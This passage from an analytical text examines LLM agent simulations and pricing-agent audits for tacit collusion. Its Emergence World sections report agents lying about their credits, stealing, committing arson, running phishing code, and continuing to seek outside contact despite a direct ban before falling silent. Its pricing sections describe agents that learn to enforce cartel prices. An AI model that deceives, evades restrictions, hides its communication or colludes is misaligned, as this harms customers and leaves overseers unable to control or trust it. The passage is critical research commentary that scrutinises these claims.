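7. Compare the result with the published value under the original conditions, and check the error against the prediction from step 1.

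The surrogate's parameters come only from individual decisions, so the group pattern remains available as a test.

Itkin's main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy from 2024 in which each household is a GPT agent that decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. Its creators reported that it reproduced two textbook economic regularities. One was *Okun's law*, by which output falls when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918 between the two. The other was the *Phillips curve*, by which inflation tends to be high when unemployment is low, with a correlation of −0.619.

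Okun's law failed the screening in step 2. Output in EconAgent is almost exactly a straight-line function of the number of households at work. If each household makes one unit when it works, ten more out of work means ten fewer units, whatever their reasons. Itkin replaced every household's decision to work with a coin toss and got a correlation of −0.998, stronger than with the GPT households. In this economy, Okun's law is an accounting identity, so it carries no information about behaviour.

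The surrogate economy passed the Phillips curve test. Wages in EconAgent follow the imbalance between supply and demand for goods, and no rule ties them directly to employment, so the correlation must come from household behaviour. Itkin hand-wrote households that work more when prices rise, then fitted the surrogate to them. The surrogate economy gave a correlation of −0.569, with a spread of 0.138 between runs, while households without that tendency produced almost no correlation. Two other mechanisms did worse. One based on spending reached only about −0.43 at its strongest, and one in which work responds to employment gave a correlation with the wrong sign. Itkin compared only three mechanisms, so the result makes the price mechanism plausible but doesn't rule out others.

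### What the Phillips curve depended on

Itkin then fitted the surrogate to decisions by DeepSeek's chat model. It has twelve parameters: six weights for the decision to work and six for the share of money to spend. Half of the prompts asked the model to reason before answering, and half described inflation in dramatic language. The numbers passed to the surrogate were the same in all four versions. These are the resulting correlations between unemployment and inflation, averaged over 24 seeds with a hundred households:

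| | Plain wording | Dramatic wording |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| Reason first | −0.73 | −0.66 |

With plain wording, the standard deviation across runs was 0.18 without reasoning and 0.10 with it. The difference between the two versions is 0.30, with a standard error of √(0.18²/24 + 0.10²/24), or about 0.04. Comparing only one run of each version would have given the wrong order about one time in fourteen.

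Reasoning strengthened the Phillips curve under both wordings, and the wording made a large difference only when the model answered without reasoning first. An investigator who tried a single prompt could have reported a clear Phillips curve or none. Related models given the reasoning prompt produced values of −0.78 and −0.84, and no set-up reliably reproduced the published −0.619. Itkin reasonably treats the exact value as specific to the model and prompt.

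The correlation also depends on the number of households. With a short prompt, it went from −0.34 for twenty households to −0.61 for five hundred, because averaging over more households removes noise that hides the relationship. A match with a published correlation therefore means little unless the group sizes match. DeepSeek's behaviour also doesn't show why EconAgent's original GPT households behaved as they did.

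### When averaging works

A surrogate of this kind treats the population as copies of one average agent. Whether that is accurate depends mostly on what the agents see. Suppose everyone sees the same signal *g*, such as the inflation rate, and agent *i* responds with f(g) plus some randomness of its own, ξᵢ. The average response is

f(g) + (ξ₁ + … + ξ_N)/N

The first term is the same for every agent, however curved the function f is. The random terms partly cancel, so if each has a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√N. With σ = 0.5, the typical error is 0.05 for a hundred agents and 0.005 for ten thousand.

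The cancellation can fail when each agent sees its own version of the signal. For example, households might work with probability 0.90 when they read the price signal correctly. If half read it too high and work with probability 0.95, and half read it too low by the same amount and work with probability 0.75, the average is 0.85. A surrogate that feeds the average signal into the response curve predicts 0.90, and adding households does not remove the error of 0.05. The error arises because the curve flattens near the top, since probabilities cannot exceed 1. If the response were a straight line, with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.80, the average would be 0.90 and the surrogate would be right.

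This is a case of Jensen's inequality: the average of a curved function differs from the function of the average. If misreadings have a standard deviation of *s*, the lasting error is roughly

m₁ ≈ ½ f″(g) s²

where f″ measures how sharply the response curves. The error shrinks with group size until the random part is as small as m₁, which happens at about

N* = v₁/m₁²

v₁ is the variance that the misreadings cause in a single agent's response. In the household example, v₁ is 0.01 and m₁ is −0.05, so N* is only 4.

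DeepSeek's decisions showed both cases. Its spending varied almost linearly with the signal, and Itkin calculated an N* of about 25,000. Its decision to work levelled off, with a calculated N* of 29, and the surrogate's error stayed at 0.018 from 100 agents to 3,200. Itkin had predicted that this error would shrink, and identified the curvature only afterwards. The calculated lasting error was also 0.018, which supports the explanation. However, the directly measured N* was about 140, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of where the error levels off.

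Shared misperceptions are harder to average away. If ten thousand agents belong to four online communities, and each community sees its own slanted feed, the errors cancel only as well as they would among four agents. Reducing the error further takes more communities, not more members in each. OASIS can produce either situation, depending on its recommendation system. With its Reddit-style ranking, which shows everyone the same popular posts, the surrogate's error almost vanished in large groups. With feeds chosen by interest, the error stopped shrinking as groups grew, until Itkin gave each community its own average.

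When agents interact only with acquaintances, a model of the group has to include who knows whom. Itkin asked DeepSeek when a Smallville character would pass on the party invitation, then simulated how the news would spread. If any character could talk to any other, all 25 heard about the party. With about six acquaintances each, an average of 11.4 heard and 4.5 came, close to the 13 and 5 in the original simulation. The comparison supports the idea that limited acquaintance kept the news from reaching everyone. The close match in numbers is weak evidence, though, because the number of acquaintances was an assumption and the result depends heavily on it: about 7 characters heard with four acquaintances each, and about 19 with ten.

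A surrogate must also account for the agents' memory, not just their present state. When Itkin gave DeepSeek a history of past conversations, earlier ones still affected how its attitude changed, with about 47 per cent of the weight of the latest.

Small errors can also build up over time. If the surrogate is wrong by at most ε at each step, and each step multiplies existing errors by at most L, the total after T steps is at most

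ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and L = 0.5, the total error never exceeds 0.02. With L = 1.2, the limit on it passes 1 after 17 steps, so it is no longer useful for a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Errors grow this way near tipping points, such as the even split in the k-and-z group.

Itkin repeated the perception test with thirteen sets of decisions from models by five companies. The main predictions, about shared and community signals, held for twelve sets and partly failed for GPT-4o mini, the smallest model. Itkin wrote down the predictions in advance but published them together with the results, so outsiders cannot confirm which came first.

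### Emergence World

A surrogate can reproduce only the kinds of behaviour its designer chose to include, but worlds with an LLM in every agent can surprise their makers. One of these worlds made headlines in May 2026. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that ran for fifteen days with ten agents each. All the researchers work for Emergence AI, a New York company that sells AI agents to businesses. The company's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, presents the platform as part of a shift "from entertainment to rigorous science".

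The towns had more than 40 locations and 120 tools, live news, and a town hall where agents voted. Agents had to maintain their energy supply to survive. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. Each of four towns ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture. The table combines results from Akkil and colleagues with crime counts from Verdict and from *Огонь, кражи и насилие* by the Russian broadcaster Пятый канал.

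| Model in the town | Agents alive after 15 days | Thefts, assaults and arsons | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 237 | 15 |

The differences are large, but each row describes a single representative run. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times", without giving the number, and report that the general character of each town stayed the same while the numbers varied. Because the ten agents in a town constantly affect one another, the town counts as one independent observation rather than ten. Even if a town collapsed in three runs out of three, its true chance of collapse could be as low as 37 per cent, since a town with that chance would collapse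 in all three runs about 5 per cent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

The towns also differed in more than temperament, and the most orderly one may simply have had the most capable agents. GPT-5-mini's agents died because they did not do the work needed to stay alive, which may reflect limited skill more than any social tendency. Akkil and colleagues describe the models as matched by cost, but Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range model, whereas the other three come from their makers' cheaper lines.

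The agents in Claude's orderly town committed no crimes, but on 18 occasions one of them asked others for credits and said it had none left when the ledger showed that it did. No other town had as many confirmed deceptions. Akkil and colleagues found these cases with an LLM classifier and then checked each one against the records. The checks were needed, since in the mixed town they confirmed only 12 of the 28 cases the classifier had flagged, partly because it had marked truthful reports of theft and arson as lies.

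### Did the neighbours change the agents?

The May study's boldest claim is that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on its neighbours, an effect Akkil and colleagues call "normative drift". Violations made up 4.6 per cent of actions in the all-Grok town but 0.4 per cent of the Grok agents' actions in the mixed one. Claude's agents went from no violations to three in the mixed town.

Three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent, are very little evidence of drift. Grok's tenfold fall is more substantial, but it has several possible causes. Grok's agents may have adopted the restraint of those around them, or they may have had fewer aggressive neighbours to strike back at. Akkil and colleagues describe the mixed town inconsistently. They attribute Grok's improvement to a "low-violation majority", but a few paragraphs later credit Claude's agents with doing research despite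 a "high-violation majority".

Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations, while the third committed three. All three ran on the same model in the same town, so their roles, their histories or chance must have made a large difference. With only one published run, nobody can tell which. Akkil and colleagues say in their limitations section that their observations illustrate what the platform can reveal and are not causal claims about the models.

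The company's public statements went further. According to Fortune (2026), the simulation's creators wrote that over long periods agents begin to explore the boundaries of fixed rules instead of simply following them. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports their view that the agents turned to crime because they had had time to develop distinct personalities. The study's results are hard to reconcile with this, because the towns' outcomes were essentially fixed within the first week, and Grok's agents were all dead by day four. Satya Nitta, the chief executive, told Verdict that no amount of safeguards within models could keep such systems predictable, and called for a separate safety layer based on formal verification. The study did not test such a layer in any town, so it could not show that one would help.

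Outside critics made some of the same objections. In *Emergence World*, the newsletter author aigovernancelead welcomed the study as a real advance in long-term testing but pointed to the engineered tools and incentives, the small number of agents, the role of chance and the lack of an independent audit. Experts cited by Пятый канал warned against treating the results as a forecast of real behaviour, and said that drawing conclusions would require repeating the experiments and explaining each change in behaviour.

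### The second run

A larger version began in late June, and the company published the results in September. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes seven towns with one model each and an eighth with a mixture, again with ten agents per town. The models were newer and included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. The researchers also staged three attacks: phishing messages from day four, a false memo on day ten warning that lawmakers planned to shut the town down, and a tool on day thirteen for searching other agents' private diaries.

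One case is enough to support some of the findings. In the Gemini town, an agent identified the phishing attack within minutes and others spread warnings, but agents still ran the attackers' code. This shows that recognising an attack does not always stop a group from complying with it. In the DeepSeek town, agents established in under three hours that no shutdown law existed. Over the next five days, agents still treated the shutdown as real more than 500 times, including 56 times by the agent that had published the correction. A designer therefore cannot assume that a correction will fix a false belief, even in the agent that wrote it.

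Single cases cannot show how often such things happen or why. Every town still running received the attacks, and there was no undisturbed town with the same model for comparison. Inc. Russia reports that Claude's agents decided, without being asked, to contact people outside the simulation, and four of them replied. The agents kept this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including a direct ban in their instructions. When the researchers cut off outside contact, the agents adopted a "vow of silence" and their messages to one another fell by about 81 per cent. The researchers imposed these restrictions one after another in a single town, so the effect of each cannot be separated from the effects of what came before.

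Much of the coverage focused on the jargon that each town developed. In the GPT-5.5 town, "clean null" meant that somebody had checked and found nothing. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports the researchers' claim that agents tried to conceal their activities, and in the Bulgarian report *Нова притеснителна симулация*, Nitta says there is clear evidence that they were trying to be less transparent. Jargon alone is poor evidence of concealment. The GPT-5.5 agents shortened their messages, as colleagues who share a context often do. The Gemini agents' messages grew longer and fuller of jargon, so they were not saving words, but longer messages do not show concealment either.

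Grok's town died out on the fourth day again when the simulation was run with Grok 4.3. This is the closest thing to a published replication, and it makes chance a less likely explanation for the collapse. It does not show how much of the collapse was due to the model and how much to the town's rules, which permanently removed any agent that spent 24 hours without energy. Qubit points out that Emergence AI sells services built on the study's conclusion that safety should lie in the system around the agents. It also notes that the data are public, so others can check such explanations.

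### People or agents

EconAgent and Smallville use language models to simulate people, so their results need to be compared with data about real people to be convincing. That comparison is hard to interpret because the models were trained on text that may already describe the expected behaviour. The Phillips curve appears in many economics texts, so a model that reasons about inflation before deciding whether to work may be recalling the textbook instead of behaving like a household. Itkin's finding that reasoning strengthens the curve is consistent with both explanations. An investigator could test this by calling inflation "signal A", or by building an economy in which the textbook response is a mistake. A model that still produced the curve when it no longer made sense would probably be recalling it from training.

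Models' training data may also include text about the simulations themselves. Itkin had an LLM classify eight published simulations from neutral descriptions, and it agreed with the hand-made classification every time, but it may have been trained on text about them.

If the aim is to understand AI agents themselves, as in the k-and-z experiment, the simulated agents need the same model, prompts, tools and incentives as the agents in use. They do not have to resemble people. Emergence World is meant to test AI agents, but it makes them resemble people by giving them names, professions, a town to live in and a menu of twenty relationship types that includes "romantic partner". That menu partly explains the romantic relationships that Verdict reports in the mixed town. A company can learn little about how its invoice-processing agents will behave from the number of arsons in Emergence World.

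Such results also go out of date quickly. Emergence AI both changed the models and added the attacks between May and September, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether newer models behave better. To find out, somebody would have to rerun the May town several times with the new models and nothing else changed.

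## Using economic models to explain behaviour in markets

A simulation shows what would happen if agents followed certain rules. In a market, an investigator can often also calculate what firms would charge if each maximised only its own profit, and what they would charge if they set prices together to maximise their joint profit. These two prices do not depend on how the agents actually behave, so the investigator can use them as benchmarks for the agents' prices. This comparison does not explain the agents' behaviour because, as Schelling warned, one usually cannot infer motives from a group pattern. To learn why prices are high, economists study how firms react when one of them undercuts the others.

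### A market with two firms

Many studies of AI pricing use a small artificial market that the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues used in 2020 to study pricing algorithms. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 dollar a unit to make. In each period both set a price at the same time, and each customer buys from one firm or from neither. The share of customers who buy from firm *i* is

sᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

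where p₁ and p₂ are the prices. The 0.25 sets how readily customers switch to a cheaper product, and the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing.

A firm that raises its price earns more per sale but loses customers. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives the point at which the two effects balance:

p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s)

When both firms satisfy this equation, each charges about 1.47. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. A single owner of both firms would not mind customers moving from one to the other, so the (1 − s) becomes (1 − 2s) and the best price rises to about 1.93, the *monopoly price*. With a hundred potential customers, the profits per period are:

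| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 (Nash) | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.925 (monopoly) | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| First cuts to 1.66, second stays at 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

Both firms earn 50% more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price. But each would earn even more by undercutting the other, so the high price would not last if they competed only once. Firms that compete repeatedly can sustain it if each expects the other to respond to a price cut by cutting its own prices. Economists call this *tacit collusion* when the firms never make an agreement. Competition law targets agreements, so it may not cover tacit collusion.

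The threat works only on firms that care enough about the future. Suppose that after one cut both firms charge the Nash price for good. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the condition under which cheating does not pay:

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N)

Here π_D is the profit from cheating, π_C the profit from colluding and π_N the Nash profit. With the profits in the table, δ must be at least about 0.4.

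### An index that cannot show collusion

Researchers usually summarise a market by placing its average price between the two benchmarks:

price index = (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

If both firms charge 1.81, the index is 0.75. A profit index works the same way, with 0 for Nash profits and 1 for monopoly profits.

The profit index and the price index can disagree badly when prices go above the monopoly level. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four firms, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. In four of the twenty runs in which Google's Gemini managed every firm, prices got stuck at 3.00. So many customers left that each firm earned less than half the Nash profit. The profit index was about −0.4, which looks like fierce competition, while the price index was about 2.3.

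Using both indices fixes that problem but still does not show whether the firms are colluding. A cartel holds together because its members are ready to punish anyone who cheats. While everyone complies, no one is punished, so the log lacks the reactions that would reveal collusion. Two firms may charge 1.81 because each fears retaliation, because both misjudge what customers will pay, or because both apply the same markup out of habit.

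### From learning algorithms to language models

Calvano and colleagues studied Q-learners, algorithms that keep a table of how profitable each price seems in each situation. Here, the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. A Q-learner tries prices at random at first and increasingly relies on the table. Pairs of Q-learners settled on prices above the Nash level. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut too, and both later returned to the high price.

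That looks like punishment, although some economists attribute such results to flaws in how the algorithms explore. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the experiment with a hundred pairs of Q-learners and 2.5 million periods of play. When one Q-learner was forced to cut its price, its rival cut by 1.3 cents for every cent of the forced cut, and the first Q-learner lost money. But the rival cut its price by almost as much after a forced price rise. The Q-learners had learned to cut their prices after any departure from the usual ones, which deters cheating but is not specific to it.

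Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer then put GPT-4 in the same market. According to Garra, they compared two prompts, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. In both, they asked the agent to seek the highest long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. In the first prompt, they added that it should not take actions that undermine profitability. In the second, they reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more. Prices rose above the Nash level with both prompts, and much further with the first.

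Fish and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence about why the agents charged high prices. When they rewound a run and replaced an agent's notes with worries about a price war, the agent charged more. This shows that such worries can raise prices, but not that the rival would have retaliated. They also found that firms tended to follow each other's previous prices, with a coefficient of 0.103 for GPT-4 under the first prompt. A firm with no interest in punishing its rival would also follow its prices, because the firm's most profitable price falls when its rival's does. Tran and Yu told OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to consider only the current period's profit, which removes any reason to punish. Its coefficient was 0.21, about twice GPT-4's.

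### Forcing a firm to cheat

Tran and Yu avoid the problem by creating the missing event. They pause a running market and copy everything in it, including the price history and the agents' notes. In the copy, they make one firm cut its price for a single period (a *forced deviation*), then let both versions continue. Both versions use the same random seeds, so the agents give the same answers until the cut changes what they see. Any later difference comes from the cut, apart from some noise in how the models run.

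Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the researchers force one of them down to 1.63 in the copy. If the other firm then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, its response is

(1.81 − 1.63) / (1.81 − 1.63) = 1

or a full match. A firm that ignored the cut would score 0.

A firm can score above 0 without punishing its rival. A firm that cares only about current profit would charge about 1.62 when its rival charges 1.81, and about 1.54 when its rival charges 1.63. When the rival cuts its price by 18 cents, the firm cuts its own by a little under 8 cents, a response of about 0.43. Tran and Yu calculate this baseline for each market and count only responses above it as evidence of punishment.

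They also ask whether cheating pays. In the example, the cut raises the cheat's profit from 32.8 to 36.7 for one period. If the cheat then returns to 1.81 while its rival charges 1.63, its profit in the second period falls to 23.0. The cheat gains 3.9 and then loses 9.8, so the rival can make the cut unprofitable by matching it for a single period. Tran and Yu say that a firm enforces a cartel, whether or not it intends to, if its response exceeds the baseline and the cut loses money.

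### Checking the test itself

Tran and Yu use agents that have no reason to collude as placebos. The most useful is an agent set to value only the current period. In a simulated stock market, two Q-learners with inside information traded cautiously, as members of a cartel would to keep prices from moving against them. The result was 86 per cent of the way from the Nash outcome to the cartel outcome. But when the researchers forced either Q-learner to trade more aggressively, it earned more and the other did not react. Placebo Q-learners, which could not be influenced by the prospect of future punishment, traded even more cautiously. The cause was a flaw in learning. Random noise sometimes made aggressive orders look unprofitable, and the Q-learners stopped trying them.

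Researchers can expose an agent's pricing habits by changing the currency. Multiplying every cost and price by ten raises the Nash price to 14.73 and the monopoly price to 19.25, but the index of any equilibrium stays the same. One trained agent always charged its cost plus 0.50. When its cost was 1, it charged 1.50, which was close to the Nash price, but when its cost was 10, it charged 10.50 and the index fell to −0.94. This check can't detect habits that scale with the currency, such as always charging twice the cost.

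Researchers also need to know that the test detects punishment when it occurs. To check this, Tran and Yu told agents running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to hold the monopoly price and respond to any substantial price cut by charging the Nash price for a period. The agents' measured response was 1.72, and cutting the price lost money.

### The same profits from different reactions

The audit's most striking result comes from agents that Tran and Yu trained themselves. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make profitable actions more likely, on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that had charged far too much before training. They trained some agents against copies of themselves. Others faced a scripted rival that always copied the agent's last price. A third group faced a scripted cheat, which charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25 per cent about half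 the time. They then paired each trained agent with its own copy and forced one of the two to cut its price by 10 per cent. These are the results for the first training run of each kind, with gains measured in periods of Nash profit:

| Trained against | Usual price | Profit (Nash = 1) | Response to the cut | Cheat's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| A rival that copies | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
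| A rival that cheats | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The last two pairs charge the same price and earn almost the same profit, but only the last pair enforces that price. The agent trained against the copying rival learned that its own cuts were costly, but it never learned to answer a cut because its rival never cut first. The agent trained against the cheat learned to match cuts because matching won back customers. When two such agents meet, this habit makes cheating unprofitable, although training never rewarded them for protecting a cartel. When Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, both charged 2.00, and the forced cuts showed which one enforced the price.

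Enforcement was unreliable and weak. It appeared in four of nine training runs against the cheat, twice only narrowly, and with so few runs the true rate could be from 14 to 79 per cent. In three other runs, the copies took turns charging the lower price after a cut, and the cut was profitable. In the remaining two, prices collapsed. Even the pairs that enforced mostly deterred only large cuts. Their usual price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price, so a small cut that both adopt brings them closer to the most profitable price. In the first run, cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable, while a cut of 20 per cent lost money.

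During training, the agent could have earned more by answering a price cut with a very low price than by matching it, because the scripted cheat then stopped undercutting for ten periods. But agents tried this only 5 to 23 times per training run, out of about 40,000 answers, which was too rarely to learn it. When Tran and Yu replaced one answer in ten with such a price war and rewarded it, the agents in all four runs learned to wage price wars. In three of the four, they did so only in circumstances like those in which Tran and Yu had imposed them. An agent's behaviour in training therefore does not reliably predict how it will treat a copy of itself.

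### What prompted models did

Companies are more likely to prompt an existing model to set prices than to train one. Tran and Yu tested nine prompted models in the pricing market, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Several others reached high prices without any sign of enforcement, and changing the currency usually changed their index. Qwen3-32B followed its rival's price cut by more than the baseline, but so did its placebo version, so the response does not show that it was punishing the cut.

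The index was even less reliable in the stock market. Most of the models that answered without reasoning first hardly changed the size of their orders when the volume of random trading changed, although the best order size grows in proportion to that volume. The same pair of Qwen3-8B traders therefore had an index of −5.10 when there was little random trading, which is far more competitive than the Nash equilibrium, and 1.37 when there was a lot, which is more collusive than a full cartel.

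GPT-5.2 matched a 10 per cent price cut almost exactly (1.01, against a baseline of 0.37). Yet only two of its eight markets settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. In one of those two markets, both firms charged 1.81, and one agent's plan included the aim of "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". Tran and Yu rebuilt that market with the same history and plans but told the agents that only the current period counted. The response fell to 0.40, about what a firm maximising current profit would do. The agents fully followed their written plan to match cuts only when future periods also counted.

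That comparison is the best evidence of a strategic motive in any of the prompted models, though it comes from four forced price cuts in one market, which the researchers picked because its prices were high. The cheat's losses are less informative, because it lost about as much from a cut against the placebo as in one of the two cartel-like markets. Tran and Yu are therefore right to rely on the size of the response. The agents' writing could not replace this test, since most agents that mentioned price wars never waged one.

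The audit has practical limits too. The trained models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may learn other strategies. Commercial interfaces also don't reliably reproduce the same answers from the same random seed. When Tran and Yu copied a market and changed nothing, the two versions agreed in 94 to 98 per cent of answers from a model on their own computers, but in only 23 to 45 per cent of those from OpenAI's interface. This makes the measurements noisier but doesn't bias them. The test would also miss a firm that tolerates one price cut but punishes repeated ones. It also needs a market that researchers can copy, so a regulator examining a live one would have to build a replica or compare similar markets.

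### When the agents differ

Competing firms may use different models, give them different instructions or have different data. Keppo and colleagues tested such differences in the two-firm market with a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, running each set-up ten times. Two agents told to value the future highly settled on prices 22 per cent above the Nash price. The gap was 10 per cent when one agent was told to care only about the present, and 7 per cent when both were told to value the future highly but one could not see its rival's past prices.

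Their model explains why information should matter. If the rival notices a cut only with probability ρ, the condition for collusion becomes

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / [π_D − π_C + ρ(π_C − π_N)]

With the profits from the first table, the required δ rises from about 0.4 when the rival sees every price cut to about 0.56 when it sees half of them and 0.72 when it sees a quarter. The experimental results changed in the predicted direction, but they do not show that the threat of punishment caused the change, because the researchers measured prices and did not force any cuts.

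Keppo and colleagues also report that adding sellers breaks up collusion, but their figures understate how much survives. They compare every market with 1.47, the Nash price for two firms, although that price falls as firms enter. Recalculating it with the same demand formula gives higher premiums:

| Sellers | Average price | Reported premium | Nash price for that number | Recalculated premium |
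|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Four sellers kept about the same premium as two. With five sellers, prices never settled. The 1.51 figure is the average of the lowest price in each run's last period, so even the cheapest seller charged well above the competitive level.

Differences between models do not always lower prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired their model with a smaller one of 14 billion parameters, prices took longer to settle but ended 21 per cent above the Nash level. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one to follow. Lee mixed the cheapest models from four companies in markets of four firms, with reasoning off or at its minimum, and ran each mixture twenty times.

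| Firms in the market | Profit index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less profitable than uniform ones. The effect seemed to depend on which models took part, but the evidence for any single mixture is weak after allowing for the number of comparisons. Markets with two GPT firms almost never settled, because GPT kept adjusting its price and the others kept responding.

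The high prices that Lee describes as collusion seem to come more from habit. Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 of its appearances, and Claude at exactly 2.50. Prices then fell for about thirty periods and mostly stayed where they were after that. From then on, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude 18 per cent, which is little retaliation for a cartel. However, undercuts in a log do not happen at random, so forcing an agent to undercut would be a better test.

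The same inertia determined which models profited most. In a market with two Gemini firms and two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek firm a profit advantage equal to 28 per cent of the gap between Nash and monopoly profits. Across all six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Lee says the order was the same when all four models competed, except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

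### What each explanation means for remedies

Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should look at prices, because high prices harm customers whatever produced them, and that measuring outcomes is "the only currently feasible diagnostic". The harm is a good reason to act, but a regulator also needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. The claim about feasibility is too pessimistic, because a forced deviation costs about as much to run as the original experiment, at least where researchers can copy the market.

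If a threat of punishment keeps prices high, hiding rivals' recent prices should lower them, because firms cannot punish price cuts they do not see. Hiding prices would not affect an agent that always charges twice its cost, but changing that agent's prompt or model might. Telling GPT-5.2 to ignore future profits was enough to stop the punishment, but few firms would willingly give an agent that instruction.

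Simply telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of firms that chose quantities instead of prices and could divide markets between them. A written ban brought no reliable improvement over 90 runs, but an outside system that watched the market and imposed penalties cut the share of runs with severe collusion from 50 to 5.6 per cent. Garra had somewhat more success with a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and the prompt that had produced the higher prices for Fish and colleagues, the price index fell from 0.57 to 0.24 when the warning was added. There were only seven runs of each kind, and most still ended above the Nash price.

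Garra also tried reducing the profits that agents saw:

profit shown = actual profit − φX

Here X is the firm's accumulated overcharge, and φ is the chance of detection, which rises as the market price moves above the Nash level. The index fell to 0.08, although nobody told the agents about the rule and their plans gave no clear sign that they had recognised it. This kind of penalty can work on any agent that learns from its profits, whether or not it is part of a cartel, so it is useful when the cause is unknown, but its success does not help identify the cause. Adding a third seller that charged random prices around 1.47 lowered prices further, to below the Nash level for the new market, though some of that drop came from ordinary competition rather than the end of collusion.

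A regulator would also have to decide whether to penalise the firm that set the high price or the one that profited most from it. In Lee's markets, the firm that set the high price often ran Gemini, which earned the least of the three models that profited from high prices. The firm that profited most usually ran DeepSeek, which gained by charging slightly less than the others.

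## Using ecological models when the population itself changes

In the pricing experiments, the same firms ran the same models from the first period to the last. But in real markets and on real platforms, companies replace their agents with ones that earn more, users copy popular agents, and owners switch off those that cost too much. A group measure can then change because the membership has changed, even if every agent behaves as before. Biologists have long studied such changes, using models of both the mix of types in a population and its total size.

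### How the mix changes

Suppose that each type of agent *i* makes up a share xᵢ of the population and has a *fitness* fᵢ, which is the rate at which its numbers grow. The *replicator equation* gives the change in its share:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here f̄ is the population's average fitness. A type gains share if it grows faster than average and loses share if it grows more slowly.

The two-firm market from the previous section provides an example. Suppose there are many such markets, and that some agents always charge 1.81 while others always charge 1.63. The demand formula gives these profits:

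| Agent's price | Profit if the rival charges 1.81 | Profit if the rival charges 1.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 32.8 | 23.0 |
| 1.63 | 36.7 | 28.3 |

The agent that charges less earns more against either rival. Suppose also that agents meet rivals at random and that each extra dollar of profit adds 5 percentage points to a type's monthly growth, because new firms copy agents that did well. If the agents that charge less start as a tenth of the population, they make up nine-tenths after about 19 months. The average price falls from 1.79 to 1.65, although no agent changes its price. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the agents had learned to compete. The spread of the fitter type also lowers the average profit, from 32.2 to 28.6.

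With a record of who joined, who left and whom the newcomers copied, an investigator can separate changes in membership from changes in the agents. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out the standard tool, the *Price equation*, which is named after the geneticist George Price:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average change from agent to successor

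Here z is any trait, and f is the number of successors an agent leaves, counting the agent itself if it stays. The covariance measures *selection*, the effect of some agents leaving more successors than others. The last term measures how much successors differ from the agents they came from, weighted by the number of successors each agent leaves.

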